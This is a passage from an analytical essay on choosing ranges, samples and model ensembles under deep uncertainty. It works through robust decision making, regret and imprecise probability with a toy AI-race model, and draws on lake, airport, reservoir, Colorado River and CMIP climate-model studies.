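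The largest regret is nearly as stable. Publishing does worst against secrecy when m is about 3.3, where it adds 0.075 to the risk of disaster. Secrecy does worst against publishing when m is about 0.8, where it adds 0.15. Any range that starts below 0.8 and extends past 3.3 includes both points, so anyone who minimizes the largest regret will choose publishing, however the runs are spaced. But if the range starts above about 1.35 and extends past 3.3, it leaves out the values of m where secrecy does the most harm, and secrecy has the smaller largest regret. The worst case is less useful in this race because it depends entirely on the bottom of the range, and at m = 0 disaster is certain under both policies.

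The critics are right that shares and averages depend on a prior, even if nobody wrote one down, but their objection doesn't apply to thresholds. A statement such as "publishing is safer if m is below 5/3" doesn't assign probabilities to values of m, so two people with opposite beliefs about m can both accept it.

They would still have to accept the model and its other inputs. At an enmity of 0.25 the crossing moves to about 2.2, and at 0.1 to about 4.1. At an enmity of 1 publishing is never safer, because the two policies tie when m is at most 1 and secrecy is safer when m is larger. If an analyst is unsure about enmity as well as m, the crossing becomes a curve instead of a point, and with ten uncertain inputs it becomes a boundary with too many dimensions to plot. Armstrong and colleagues also built a prior into the model by making every capability between 0 and m equally likely. If most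 teams were mediocre and a few were excellent, both risk formulas would change and the crossing would generally move.

### Bringing probabilities in last

Practitioners of robust decision making usually reply that they do use probabilities, but only at the end. They first find the conditions under which a policy fails, then work out how likely those conditions would have to be to change the choice of policy, and then look at the evidence on how likely they are. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) supplied the tool for the first step, scenario discovery.

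Sriver and colleagues followed this order in a study for the Port of Los Angeles. The port had to consider whether to protect a container terminal against extreme flooding at its next major upgrade, when protection would be cheapest. The researchers assumed protection would add 1 percent to the cost of the upgrade. Without protection, frequent flooding might one day force the port to rebuild early and write off a terminal with years of use left.

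The researchers gave a probability distribution to the well-understood part of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming water, because two centuries of observations constrain it. They gave only ranges to inputs that nobody could estimate with confidence. For example, a sudden acceleration from melting ice could add anything from 0 to 30 millimeters a year, and the terminal might last from 30 to 100 years. They made each range wide enough to include the boundary between futures in which protection pays for itself and futures in which it does not. This partly answers the charge that endpoints are arbitrary, since the analyst stops widening a range once it includes the boundary, whatever she believes about the values near it.

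The study's cost formula can be used to calculate how probable a future must be to justify preparing for it. In an invented case, the terminal would last 50 years, but flooding would force the port to rebuild it after 20. At the study's discount rate of 5 percent a year, the loss in today's money is 22 percent of the cost of an upgrade. Paying 1 percent of that cost to avoid the loss makes sense if the chance of that future is above about 4.5 percent. If the flooding came after 40 years, the loss would be only 2.7 percent, and the chance would have to be above 37 percent. The port's managers can then ask scientists whether the probability is clearly above or below such a figure, which is easier to answer than a request for the full distribution.

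The same can be done for the AI race. Suppose m is either 0.8, where secrecy adds 0.15 to the risk, or 3.3, where publishing adds 0.075. Secrecy is the better choice only if the probability of the higher value is above two-thirds. An official who puts that probability at 20 percent and another who puts it at 50 percent disagree substantially, but both should publish. A third who puts it at 80 percent should choose secrecy, and all three can see that her choice differs because she thinks the higher value is more likely.

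Leaving probabilities until last removes most of the effect of the sampling in this example, but some of the prior remains. With a whole range of values instead of two, the minimum probability of m exceeding 5/3 that makes secrecy the better choice depends on how much is at stake on average on each side of the crossing, and the analyst needs weights to take that average. Across the six samples in the table, this minimum is 79, 58, 61, 62, 58 and 50 percent, in row order. The share of futures above 5/3 varies much more, from 5 to 84 percent.

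### Choosing what is good enough

A government with a threshold and no agreed probabilities still has to choose. One proposal is robust satisficing, which means looking for a policy that will be good enough in as many circumstances as possible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso recommend it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011) as a standard of rational choice when trying to maximize expected value may be self-deceptive.

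Mogensen and Thorstad trace the version used in robust decision making to a rule that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Starr thought the Laplace criterion relied too heavily on a single set of probabilities. His domain criterion considers every possible set and chooses the policy that performs best under the most sets. But to compare policies this way, he had to treat all the sets as equally likely, so he was still assigning equal weights, only to sets of probabilities instead of to states of the world.

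Mogensen and Thorstad describe an old argument, from the statistician Leonard Savage, that assigning probabilities to probabilities achieves nothing. Suppose an official thinks the probability that m is high is either 40 or 80 percent and gives each figure equal weight. Her probability that m is high is then 60 percent, so she still has the single number she wanted to avoid.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply to Savage's argument, which assumes that one of the candidate probabilities is correct and the official doesn't know which. If the evidence is too thin to make any of them correct, then weights on the candidates are not probabilities of anything and need not reduce to a single figure. But Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how persuasive this is. Writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. Analysts who count futures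 also can't use this reply, because exactly one future will happen.

In the two-team race, a fixed standard of "good enough" removes the need to weight the futures. Suppose a government will accept a risk of up to 20 percent. Secrecy meets that standard once m reaches 1.94, and publishing once m reaches 2.32. Secrecy is therefore good enough wherever publishing is, and in some other futures too, so no weighting can put publishing ahead. If the government will accept 30 percent, the cutoffs are 1.58 for secrecy and 1.48 for publishing, and no weighting can put secrecy ahead. The choice depends on how much risk the government tolerates, which is a question for politicians rather than modelers. This works because the risk falls steadily as m rises under both policies. With several inputs, each policy will usually be good enough in some futures where the other is not, and the weights will matter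 again.

### How regret depends on the list of policies

Studies in this tradition often count a policy as good enough if its regret is small. Mogensen and Thorstad object that whether a policy passes then depends on which other policies the analyst has listed.

They compare the rules to elections in which each set of probabilities under consideration counts as a voter. Starr's rule resembles an ordinary election, in which each voter names one favorite. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40 percent prefer the tax alone. The combination wins if those are the only two options. If the ballot instead lists two versions of it, with a larger and a smaller subsidy, its supporters may split evenly and the tax will win with 40 percent. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one version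 would also approve the other, so the split would not occur. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, which Mogensen and Thorstad count in its favor.

The advantage disappears if adding an option changes what voters find acceptable, as it does when they judge options by regret. In the race model, for example, the safest situation is still the one in which neither team knows even its own capability. The risk there is 1 − m when m is below 1, and zero above that. A government could hardly keep a company from knowing its own capability, but an analyst might list the option for completeness.

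Suppose m runs evenly from 0 to 5, and a policy passes in any future where its regret is at most 0.1. When publishing and secrecy are the only options, publishing passes in every future and secrecy in 84 percent. When the analyst adds total ignorance as a third option, publishing passes in 9 percent and secrecy in 49 percent. Their order reverses even though the risk under each is unchanged. If the government then rules out total ignorance as impossible and takes the runner-up, it will choose secrecy, but it would have chosen publishing if the third option had never been added.

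After this change, the largest regret rises to about 0.42 for publishing and 0.56 for secrecy, so minimizing the largest regret still happens to favor publishing.

Mogensen and Thorstad recommend judging policies by a fixed standard rather than by comparison with the alternatives, especially where catastrophe is possible. If nobody could have prevented a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable, the regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. Lempert, Popper and Bankes had defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. That is a fair description of officials, but it is a poor reason for a society to accept a higher risk of disaster. Regret is still useful for showing where two policies differ, but a fixed limit on risk is a better test of whether either is acceptable.

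### Using a set of probabilities

An analyst who finds one probability too precise and a bare range too vague can use a set of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise probability. The IPCC does something similar when it defines terms such as "likely" as probability intervals and separately reports how confident its experts are.

In the race where m is either 0.8 or 3.3, experts might agree only that the higher value has a probability between 40 and 80 percent. At 40 percent, the expected risk is 35 percent under publishing and 41 percent under secrecy. At 80 percent, it is 21 percent under publishing and 18 percent under secrecy. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules give different answers.

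- Under the "Liberal" rule, a policy is permissible if it is best for at least one probability in the set. Both policies qualify.
- Under the "Conservative" rule, it has to be best for every probability in the set. Neither qualifies.
- A third rule, MaxMinEU, compares the policies by their worst expected results. That means 35 percent against 41 percent, so it selects publishing.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules depend too much on one or two extreme members of the set. A policy could do well under nearly every probability the evidence allows and still lose to another policy because of its result at one extreme. They want the other members to count too, but that again raises the question of how to weight them.

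A race modeler would also have to explain where 40 and 80 percent came from. If the experts had said 40 to 60 percent, all three rules would have selected publishing, because the whole set would lie below two-thirds. Imprecise probabilities usefully express partial knowledge that a bare range leaves out. But somebody still has to choose the endpoints, and a critic who distrusted the range for m has no reason to trust these more.

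### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian, who expresses every uncertainty as a probability and revises it as evidence arrives, will think most of this unnecessary. If shares of futures are really probabilities, the Bayesian will say, the analyst should state her best probabilities openly and choose the policy with the best expected result. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who gives this advice for climate policy. Broome concedes that the evidence does not settle the probabilities, but tells policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values".

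Even someone who refuses to state a probability will act as if she had one. In the simplified race, if a government wants to minimize expected risk and chooses to publish, it is acting as though the higher value of m had a probability below two-thirds. Bayesians would prefer that the government state this belief so that others can question it. Defenders of exploratory modeling want assumptions stated openly for the same reason.

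Mogensen and Thorstad answer that a policy chosen to suit a best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. A Bayesian can reply that the calculation already weights the bad outcomes by their probabilities. The dispute is then about whether anyone should trust those weights. Sriver and colleagues point out that experts tend to be overconfident, and have been too certain even in their published estimates of physical constants such as the speed of light. This is a reason to doubt ranges as well as weights, since an overconfident expert will set the endpoints too close together.

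*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* offers the Bayesian a different reply. It accepts that the right choice may well be the one with the best expected result, but denies that people must calculate expected results to find it. Someone who acts out of love for her family may benefit them more than someone who calculates the expected value of each kindness. Similarly, methods such as robust decision making may lead institutions to good choices at a reasonable cost. Under deep uncertainty, a Bayesian model detailed enough to do as well would be enormously expensive, and many reputable consultants would refuse to build one because they could not make it reliable. A more complex model can also predict worse than a simple one if its builders fit it too closely to limited data.

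This explains how a person could accept Bayesian theory and still use exploratory modeling. It also means that, to justify the shortcut, defenders of exploratory modeling have to show that it usually leads to good choices, which they can't do by arguing about the nature of probability.

Sriver and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence. They analyzed the port's decision with both robust decision making and a full probabilistic analysis, and the two methods led to similar recommendations under several idealized projections of sea level. A Bayesian could conclude that robust decision making added nothing. The researchers reply that it gave decision-makers different information, since it separated well-supported estimates from weak ones and showed which conditions would justify the investment. They also argue that treating a deeply uncertain input as well understood is worse than the reverse.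 The first mistake may lead an analyst to recommend a policy that fails in a future she never examined, while the second wastes computer time. This probably understates the second mistake, because discarding good evidence about probabilities can also lead to a worse choice.

Mogensen and Thorstad see little prospect of direct evidence soon about policies meant to last many decades, because nobody can yet observe how the decisions turned out. The evaluations they mention cover how decision-makers use and perceive the tools today. Lempert and colleagues themselves wrote in 2006 that only empirical tests could show whether robust decision making leads to better decisions than traditional methods.

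## Experiments that change the ranges and compare the results

To test whether a recommendation depends on an analyst's choice of ranges, researchers keep the model and policies the same, change the ranges or the sample of futures, and rerun the analysis. They cannot rerun an AI race to find out whether that choice led to bad advice. In the two-team race, the recommendation often changed, but that race had only two policies and one uncertain input. Studies of a lake, an airport and two river systems have made similar checks on larger problems, and their findings differ on how much the sampling matters.

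### A lake, 300 samples and 4,611 plans

The best evidence that sampling matters little comes from *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020), which uses the lake problem, a standard test case for planning under deep uncertainty. Phosphorus enters a lake from a town's industry and from natural sources, and the lake removes some and recycles some. If the concentration passes a critical level, the lake's condition can change abruptly. The town has to decide how much phosphorus industry may release in each of the next 100 years. McPhail and colleagues judged each plan by the highest phosphorus concentration, the share of the time the lake stayed below the critical level, and the economic benefit.

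Five inputs were uncertain: the average natural inflow, its variability, the rates of removal and recycling, and the discount rate on future benefits. The researchers took a range for each from earlier studies, such as 0.1 to 0.45 for the removal rate. They then spread futures over those ranges in three ways.

- A uniform sample covered the whole space evenly.
- A diverse sample started from four contrasting futures and clustered many runs around each, much as planners do when they run several climate models on a few emissions pathways.
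- A targeted sample ran in a line from the worst value of every input to the best value of every input.

The 300 samples each held between 20 and 100 futures, for a total of 18,000. The 4,611 plans came from a search algorithm that looked for good compromises in a single reference future. McPhail and colleagues scored every plan on every sample with eleven robustness metrics, including the average, the worst case, the largest regret and the share of futures with acceptable results.

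They compared two samples by measuring how much each plan's score differed between them. They also calculated a rank correlation, which is based on how often the two samples agree about which plan in a pair ranks higher. It equals 1 if the samples order all the plans identically and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

The plans' scores often changed by more than 10 percent, but their rankings mostly stayed the same. Changing the sample tended to raise or lower the scores together, so the same plans stayed near the top. Adding more futures to a sample made little difference to the rankings.

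The exceptions included metrics that describe the shape of a plan's results, such as how lopsided they are, and a metric that adds up results below the median. These sometimes ranked the plans quite differently from one sample to another. The best-case metric was also unstable when the researchers applied it to the share of time below the critical level. Nearly every plan reaches 100 percent in some favorable future, so almost all of them tie, and a single plan slipping to 99 percent disturbs the correlation.

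This is good evidence against the idea that an analyst can get any ranking she likes by respacing the runs. It is weaker evidence about which plan a town should adopt. McPhail and colleagues ranked the plans on one measure at a time. If one plan releases less phosphorus than another in every year, it leaves a cleaner lake in every future, and no sample can reverse their ranking on that measure. A sample can reverse a ranking only if each plan does better in some futures. Among 4,611 plans that range from strict to lax, there are probably many pairs in which one plan does better in every future, which keeps the correlation high.

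Important reversals are also possible when the correlation is high. The plans form about 10.6 million pairs. If the correlation between two samples is 0.95, they rank 2.5 percent of those pairs, or some 266,000, in opposite orders. An official who must adopt one plan cares mainly about the pairs near the top of the ranking.

All 300 samples also lay inside the same five ranges, so the study tested how the runs were spaced within the ranges, not where the ranges should end. If the lake's true removal rate were 0.05, none of the samples would contain it, however closely their results agreed. McPhail and colleagues expect their particular results to be specific to this case.

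### Plans that win on narrow ranges and lose on wide ones

Changing the endpoints of a range can reverse the ranking of two plans. McPhail and colleagues cite an experiment on airport planning in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when future demand varied over a narrow range, but worse when the range was wide.

*Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010), an early version of that work, describes the two plans for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Under the fixed plan, the airport would open a new runway in 2020 and move up to 70,000 flights a year to two smaller airports, whether or not demand required it. Under the adaptive plan, it would prepare for both steps but start building the runway only if traffic passed 450,000 flights a year or changing winds raised use of the cross-wind runway by more than 10 percent. It would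 move flights elsewhere as traffic approached 510,000, and limit growth if the area affected by noise expanded by 20 percent.

The researchers tested each plan on 40 combinations of inputs such as population, wind and engine technology, each with 50 random demand paths. After thirty years, the noisy area covered between 2.4 and 44.2 square kilometers under the fixed plan and between 6.7 and 37.8 under the adaptive plan. The adaptive plan removed the worst outcomes and some of the best. It could also leave more demand unmet, up to about 948,000 flights over the period, compared with 540,000 under the fixed plan.

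The journal version, *Assessing the Efficacy of Dynamic Adaptive Planning of Infrastructure* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2012), reports that the fixed plan did better in only a small part of the spectrum of futures. An analyst whose range fit inside that part would recommend the fixed plan. It probably does better there because the runway is ready on time if the forecast is right, whereas the adaptive plan waits for one of its triggers and then for five years of construction. The width of the range therefore reflects how much the planners trust the forecast, and whoever sets it largely determines which plan is chosen.

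A technical choice can also narrow a range, even if no one describes it that way. To simulate yearly swings in demand, the researchers fitted several distributions to growth records from the world's 30 largest airports. The Cauchy distribution, in which extreme swings are fairly common, fitted slightly better than the lognormal they used. By their figures, the records were about nine times as likely under the best-fitting Cauchy as under the lognormal, which is a small difference over eight years of data from 30 airports. They rejected the Cauchy because it could produce a fall in demand of more than 100 percent. That is a sensible reason, but they could have kept the Cauchy and ruled out the impossible falls. Since wide ranges favor the adaptive plan, larger swings would probably have strengthened their conclusion.

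Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, varied both the width of the ranges and how the sampled values were distributed within them. They applied robust decision making to a reservoir system in Ethiopia under four sets of assumptions, drawing the climate inputs from a uniform distribution, a normal distribution, and an extended version of each. They sampled two economic inputs in a similar way. They judged the reservoirs by how much of farmers' water demand they met and by their net present value.

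The extended distributions produced lower robustness scores, which is unsurprising if they add harsher futures. The choice of distribution could also change which conditions scenario discovery identified as dangerous for the most robust reservoir. This problem is more serious because planners use those conditions to decide what to guard against.

Reis and Shortridge recommend extended, uniform distributions. These are good for finding a policy's weak points, because they include extreme combinations of inputs that a bell curve rarely produces, but they are a poor basis for counting successes. If an analyst doubles the width of five ranges and samples them evenly, only 1 future in 32 has all five inputs inside the original ranges. The share of futures in which a policy does well then depends mostly on how it performs when at least one input is outside those ranges.

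The advice also doesn't specify how far to extend the ranges. In their port study, Sriver and colleagues widened each range until it included the boundary between success and failure.

### Which water users run short

In the Upper Colorado River Basin, hundreds of rights holders compete for limited water under the law of prior appropriation, which gives priority to older rights in a shortage. Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, used the basin to test a common claim about exploratory modeling. Analysts call a study "scenario neutral" if it covers plausible futures without judging how likely they are. Quinn and colleagues answer that such studies still assume something about the range of each input and about whether the inputs vary independently. They ran the analysis with four designs:

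- an even sample of river conditions centered on recent history
- futures based on climate projections
- futures based on reconstructions of the river's flow before modern records
- an even sample wide enough to span the other three designs

For each design, they calculated how much each input contributed to the variation in a user's shortages and ranked the users by robustness. Both the most important inputs and the ranking changed with the design. According to a summary in the science magazine Eos, the distribution of shortages and the choice of factors to monitor could vary starkly.

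Part of this effect is arithmetic. Suppose a user's shortage is the sum of two independent inputs with ranges of equal width, sampled evenly. Each input accounts for half of the variance in the shortage. If the analyst doubles the width of one range, that input's share rises to 80 percent, because variance grows with the square of the width. The user is no more sensitive to a given change in that input, which now simply varies over a wider range. An agency that spends its monitoring budget on the "most important" input may therefore be acting partly on the analyst's choice of range.

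The assumption of independence can matter just as much. Suppose a policy copes with heat or drought alone but fails when they coincide, where each means the worst fifth of its range. Heat and drought coincide in 4 percent of futures if they are independent but in 20 percent if they always occur together, so the policy fails five times as often in the second case even though neither range has changed. *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems* (Hadjimichael, 2026) describes work on the same basin that now uses a weather generator to explore different relationships between temperature and precipitation.

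### Why the lake's ranking held and the river's changed

Much of the apparent conflict arises because McPhail and colleagues ranked policies, while Quinn and colleagues ranked users. All the plans are for the same lake, so a harsher sample tends to hurt them all. Users of a river differ in location, legal priority and need, so the same change in the sample can hurt one user and not another. In Hadjimichael's simulations of hundreds of thousands of futures, users fare very differently under identical conditions. Even for a single user, the main cause of mild shortages may differ from the main cause of severe ones.

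A change in the ranking of users therefore doesn't show that the ranking of policies would change. But it matters directly to a government deciding whom to protect, and it could affect the ranking of policies that help different users.

The two studies also differ in what they measured. In the lake study, economic benefit varied smoothly with the inputs, and different samples gave fairly similar scores. The phosphorus measures changed sharply at the lake's tipping points, and their scores diverged more between samples. The diverse samples differed most from the others, because their clusters could miss a whole level of performance.

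Yet the ranking of plans mostly held for the phosphorus measures too. A threshold can reverse a ranking only if the policies fail in different futures, as plans built for different levels of demand do.

### Exploring the designs as well

Patrick Reed, who worked on the Colorado study, drew a lesson from it for the whole field in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*. He writes that there is "no strictly neutral way" to explore complex problems of this kind, and that researchers should also explore their experimental designs, trying several for the same reason that they try several values of an input.

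The obvious objection is that comparing designs leads to a regress, since somebody has to choose which designs to compare. Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan (2018), in *Towards an Analytical Framework for Experimental Design in Exploratory Modeling*, list the decisions involved: which outcomes to measure, which inputs to vary, over what ranges, with what sampling method, and in how many runs. They argue that the field has paid too little attention to these decisions even though they affect the conclusions. With three options for each decision there would be 243 designs, and a critic could still ask who picked the options. Using a single very wide design doesn't avoid the problem either. The Colorado River design that spanned all the others still assumed that inputs were uniformly distributed and independent.

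How serious the regress is depends on how the analyst uses the designs. Suppose a policy does acceptably in 90, 80, 40 and 30 percent of futures under four designs of equal size. If the analyst pools the runs and reports 60 percent, she has built one larger sample with its own implied prior, and the critic is right. Reporting that the policy did well in two of the four designs is no better, because it counts designs instead of futures.

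She can instead keep the results separate and give a reason for trusting each design. Someone who expects the river to behave much as it has recently will trust the design based on history, while someone who trusts climate models will prefer the one based on projections. If both designs favor the same policy, they can agree on it without settling their dispute about the climate. If the designs favor different policies, they know that their dispute affects the choice of policy. This use fits the researchers' advice, reported in Eos, to consider numerous competing hypotheses.

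A critic can always propose another design, so the regress has no natural end. But the critic now has to show that there is reason to take the new design seriously and that it changes the choice. Pointing out that somebody chose the ranges is not enough to establish either, since that is true of every study.

This reply assumes that critics have enough computing time to run the model. *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Bonham 2023) mentions an earlier analysis of the Colorado River that needed two months of continuous computing, so four designs of that size would take eight months on the same equipment. Bonham developed a way to test whether a smaller sample would do, which draws subsets from 500 futures, ranks the policies again on each subset, and compares the result with the ranking on the full set. A subset counts as accurate if the rank correlation is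 at least 0.975, which allows the two rankings to disagree on about 1 pair of policies in 80.

The method in Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues' (2024) journal article deliberately keeps the ranges and distributions of the subsets close to those of the full set. It treats the ranking on all the futures as the correct one, so a subset can pass the test and still omit everything the original set omits. The method can reduce the computation needed to explore designs, but it cannot replace that exploration. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) cites the article in explaining how the agency tested new rules for the Colorado River's reservoirs.

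Other recent work on the river gives analysts better grounds for choosing a design. In *Quantifying and Classifying Streamflow Ensembles Using a Broad Range of Metrics*, Salehabadi, Tarboton and colleagues offer statistical measures for comparing sets of possible river flows and judging whether a set suits a study. In *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems*, Hadjimichael, Reed and colleagues (2024) built a framework that lets analysts vary the definition of a harmful impact as well as the droughts. Analysts still need judgment to use either one, but a reader can dispute a stated measure of suitability more easily than an unexplained range.

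### Races that switch at a threshold

Outcomes in AI race models often change abruptly, like the lake at its tipping points, rather than smoothly, like the lake's economic benefit. In the RAND game between two countries, mutual restraint stops being stable as soon as the shared harm from acceleration falls below the gain from accelerating first.

An invented exercise shows how different designs would affect such a model. One policy is an agreement to share the winnings, which halves the gap between first and second place and so halves the temptation. The other is a penalty of 10 for a country that accelerates. The temptation and the shared cost are both uncertain, and a policy succeeds in a future if it makes mutual restraint stable there.

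| Range of both inputs | Spread of futures | Success of sharing | Success of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | Even and independent | 75% | 78% |
| 0 to 60 | Even and independent | 75% | 65% |
| 0 to 60 | Four tight clusters, with each input near 15 or 45 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 to 60 | Cost always equal to temptation | 100% | 100% |
| 0 to 60 | Cost falls from 60 to 0 as temptation rises | 67% | 58% |

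Widening the ranges reverses the ranking, as it did in the airport case. The four clusters don't show the difference between the policies because they leave out the futures in which sharing succeeds and the penalty fails. Linking the inputs moves the penalty's score from 65 percent to as high as 100 or as low as 58, but never puts the penalty ahead. So only some design changes in this game repeat the pattern from the lake case, where scores moved but rankings mostly held.

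In every design, the two policies are equally strong when the temptation is 20. Sharing halves the temptation and the penalty reduces it by 10, so sharing is stronger above 20 and the penalty is stronger below it. An analyst who reported only the success rates would leave out this threshold, which two governments would need to know to argue about the size of the temptation.

Race modelers will also find it harder to justify their designs. Researchers studying the Colorado could base theirs on a century of records, reconstructions of earlier flows, and climate models. One design for an AI race might draw on the missile race of the 1950s, and another on experiments in which people play race games for small prizes. People who disagree about AI races will often disagree about whether either comparison is relevant.

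## What climate model ensembles show about choosing models

The lake and river experiments mostly changed a model's inputs and left its structure alone. An analyst who suspects that the structure is arbitrary can run several models built by different teams. Climate scientists have done this systematically since 1990, so their experience is the best available test of whether adding models makes the results less arbitrary.

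A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and solves known physical equations for each cell. Modelers use simplified formulas to approximate clouds and other processes that are too small for the grid to capture. Research groups choose different formulas, and their models then produce different amounts of warming for the same emissions.

### A collection that nobody designed

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), groups around the world run the same experiments and publish the results in a standard format. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes. The average of many models often matches the observed climate better than any single model does, because some of the models' errors cancel.

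CMIP collects the models that institutes submit, and nobody selected them to represent the range of possible models. Climate scientists call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity". Some newer groups run adapted versions of existing models, while an established center may submit several versions of its own, such as one with a fine grid and one with a coarse grid. If an analyst counts every entry equally, a center that submits three versions gets three times the weight of a center that submits one.

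In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) describe a better ensemble as one whose models sample the possible structures in proportion to how strongly scientists believe each one is right. They think sampling all possible structures evenly would be both impossible and undesirable. Their ideal ensemble would therefore still contain a prior, but it would reflect scientific judgment instead of which institutes had the money to take part.

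### Shared code and shared errors

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped climate models by how temperature or precipitation in their output varied over space and time, and the groups matched many known relationships between the models. Models from the same institute resembled each other, as did models that used versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that the next generation agreed better with observations and the poorest models had disappeared. But most of the new models were still closely tied to their predecessors, and some modeling groups had exchanged code and ideas.

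Kuma and colleagues used published descriptions of the models' code to trace 167 models back to 14 ancestors. *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023) reports that the final version of the study has 12 families. Three families supplied about 70 percent of the runs in CMIP6, the sixth phase of the project, compared with about half in the third and fifth phases. These families grew partly because other groups could easily get the code, so a model can gain influence over the average without having better physics.

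Climate models that share an ancestor often, but not always, give similar results. In CMIP6, every model descended from the British HadAM model was more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the average, and every descendant of a model from the University of California, Los Angeles, was less sensitive. The two largest families, however, were spread widely around the average.

Kuma and colleagues cite an estimate that 24 models from the third phase behaved like about 8 independent ones. A simple formula shows how little shared error this requires. If the errors of every pair of models have the same correlation r, then averaging n models reduces error as much as averaging

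n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 24 models to act like 8, r only has to be about 0.09. With the same correlation, a thousand models would act like about 11. Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping.

Jewson and Hawkins (2009) concluded in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* that the differences among models most likely understate the real uncertainty about the future climate, because the models share defects.

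### The models that warmed too fast

CMIP6 showed what can go wrong when analysts count models equally. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a guest article by climate researchers, reports that 18 percent of the CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C, meaning that a doubling of carbon dioxide in those models eventually causes more than 5°C of warming. More than a quarter of the CMIP6 models were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation.

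Other evidence pointed the opposite way. A 2020 review by Sherwood and colleagues combined temperature records, traces of ancient climates and studies of physical processes, and concluded that sensitivity was likely between 2.6 and 4.1°C. Studies also suggested that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and the ones tested on the last ice age simulated it poorly too.

The IPCC therefore stopped using the plain average of the models as its best estimate of global warming. For its sixth assessment, it averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by their agreement with observed temperatures, then combined that average with a simpler climate model tuned to the narrower range of sensitivity. This lowered projected warming in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C compared with the plain average, depending on the emissions scenario.

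The IPCC had already discarded two models in its third assessment because they projected extreme warming. Katzenberger and colleagues criticize that decision for favoring models that agree with the rest. Agreement is a poor reason to trust a model when many of the others are related to it. The IPCC had a better reason in its sixth assessment, because the evidence against high climate sensitivity did not depend on how many models agreed.

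The rise in average climate sensitivity between the fifth and sixth phases may be partly due to which model families submitted the most runs. The average rose by 0.47°C, but the rise shrank to 0.06°C when Kuma and colleagues gave each founding model equal weight and divided that weight among its descendants.

But that result depends on whether the analyst groups models by ancestry, institute or country. Kuma and colleagues also compared the two phases' climate feedbacks, the processes, such as changes in cloud, that amplify or dampen warming. Weighting by ancestry nearly halved the overall gap in feedbacks, from 67 to 37 milliwatts per square meter per degree. Weighting institutes equally increased it to 92, and weighting countries equally increased it to 82. Ancestry is the most sensible grouping because it follows the code, but it also required judgment. Two of the largest families share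 an ancestor, and Kuma and colleagues treated them as separate because they had split in the 1980s and were now large and diverse.

The IPCC's new estimates covered little beyond global temperature and sea level, so they were of limited use for studying rainfall in one region. The Carbon Brief article suggests that researchers doing such work drop models whose medium-term response to rising carbon dioxide falls outside the IPCC's likely range. The remaining models come close to the IPCC's temperature projections, but this method discards 40 percent of the models, including some that may be useful for other questions. Future drought in the North American Southwest, for example, is highly uncertain for reasons that have little to do with climate sensitivity. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot'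 models*.

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by comparing models at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, and estimating separately when the world will reach it. A hot model reaches 2°C early, but it can still show what a world that warm would be like. People who disagree about sensitivity can then accept the same description of a 2°C world, much as people with different beliefs about the two-team race could accept the same crossing point. The method works less well where impacts depend on how fast the world warms.

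### How scientists weight models now

As of 2026, climate scientists have not agreed on a replacement for weighting all models equally. Katzenberger and colleagues report that most studies still use a simple average. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) describes growing evidence that equal weighting is not the best choice, but finds no consensus on how observations of today's climate should constrain projections in general.

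One possible approach is to weight climate models by how well they forecast observations not used to set the weights, as *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) does. Other schemes also give less weight to models that resemble one another.

Every weighting scheme has to assume that models that simulated the past climate well will also project the future climate well. Katzenberger and colleagues cite evidence that a model's past performance is only weakly related to how much change it projects. Modelers also often judge a model against the same observations they adjusted it to match, and a model can match the record because two of its errors cancel. Weighting therefore replaces one arbitrary choice with several others that scientists can at least debate.

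*A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) extends the approach to scenarios of future economies and emissions, which are also an unplanned collection. These scenarios are closer to AI race models than climate models are, because they depend on what people will decide to do.

### When agreement among models is evidence

The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for using several models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He thought that no manageable model could be general, realistic and precise at once, so biologists should study a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

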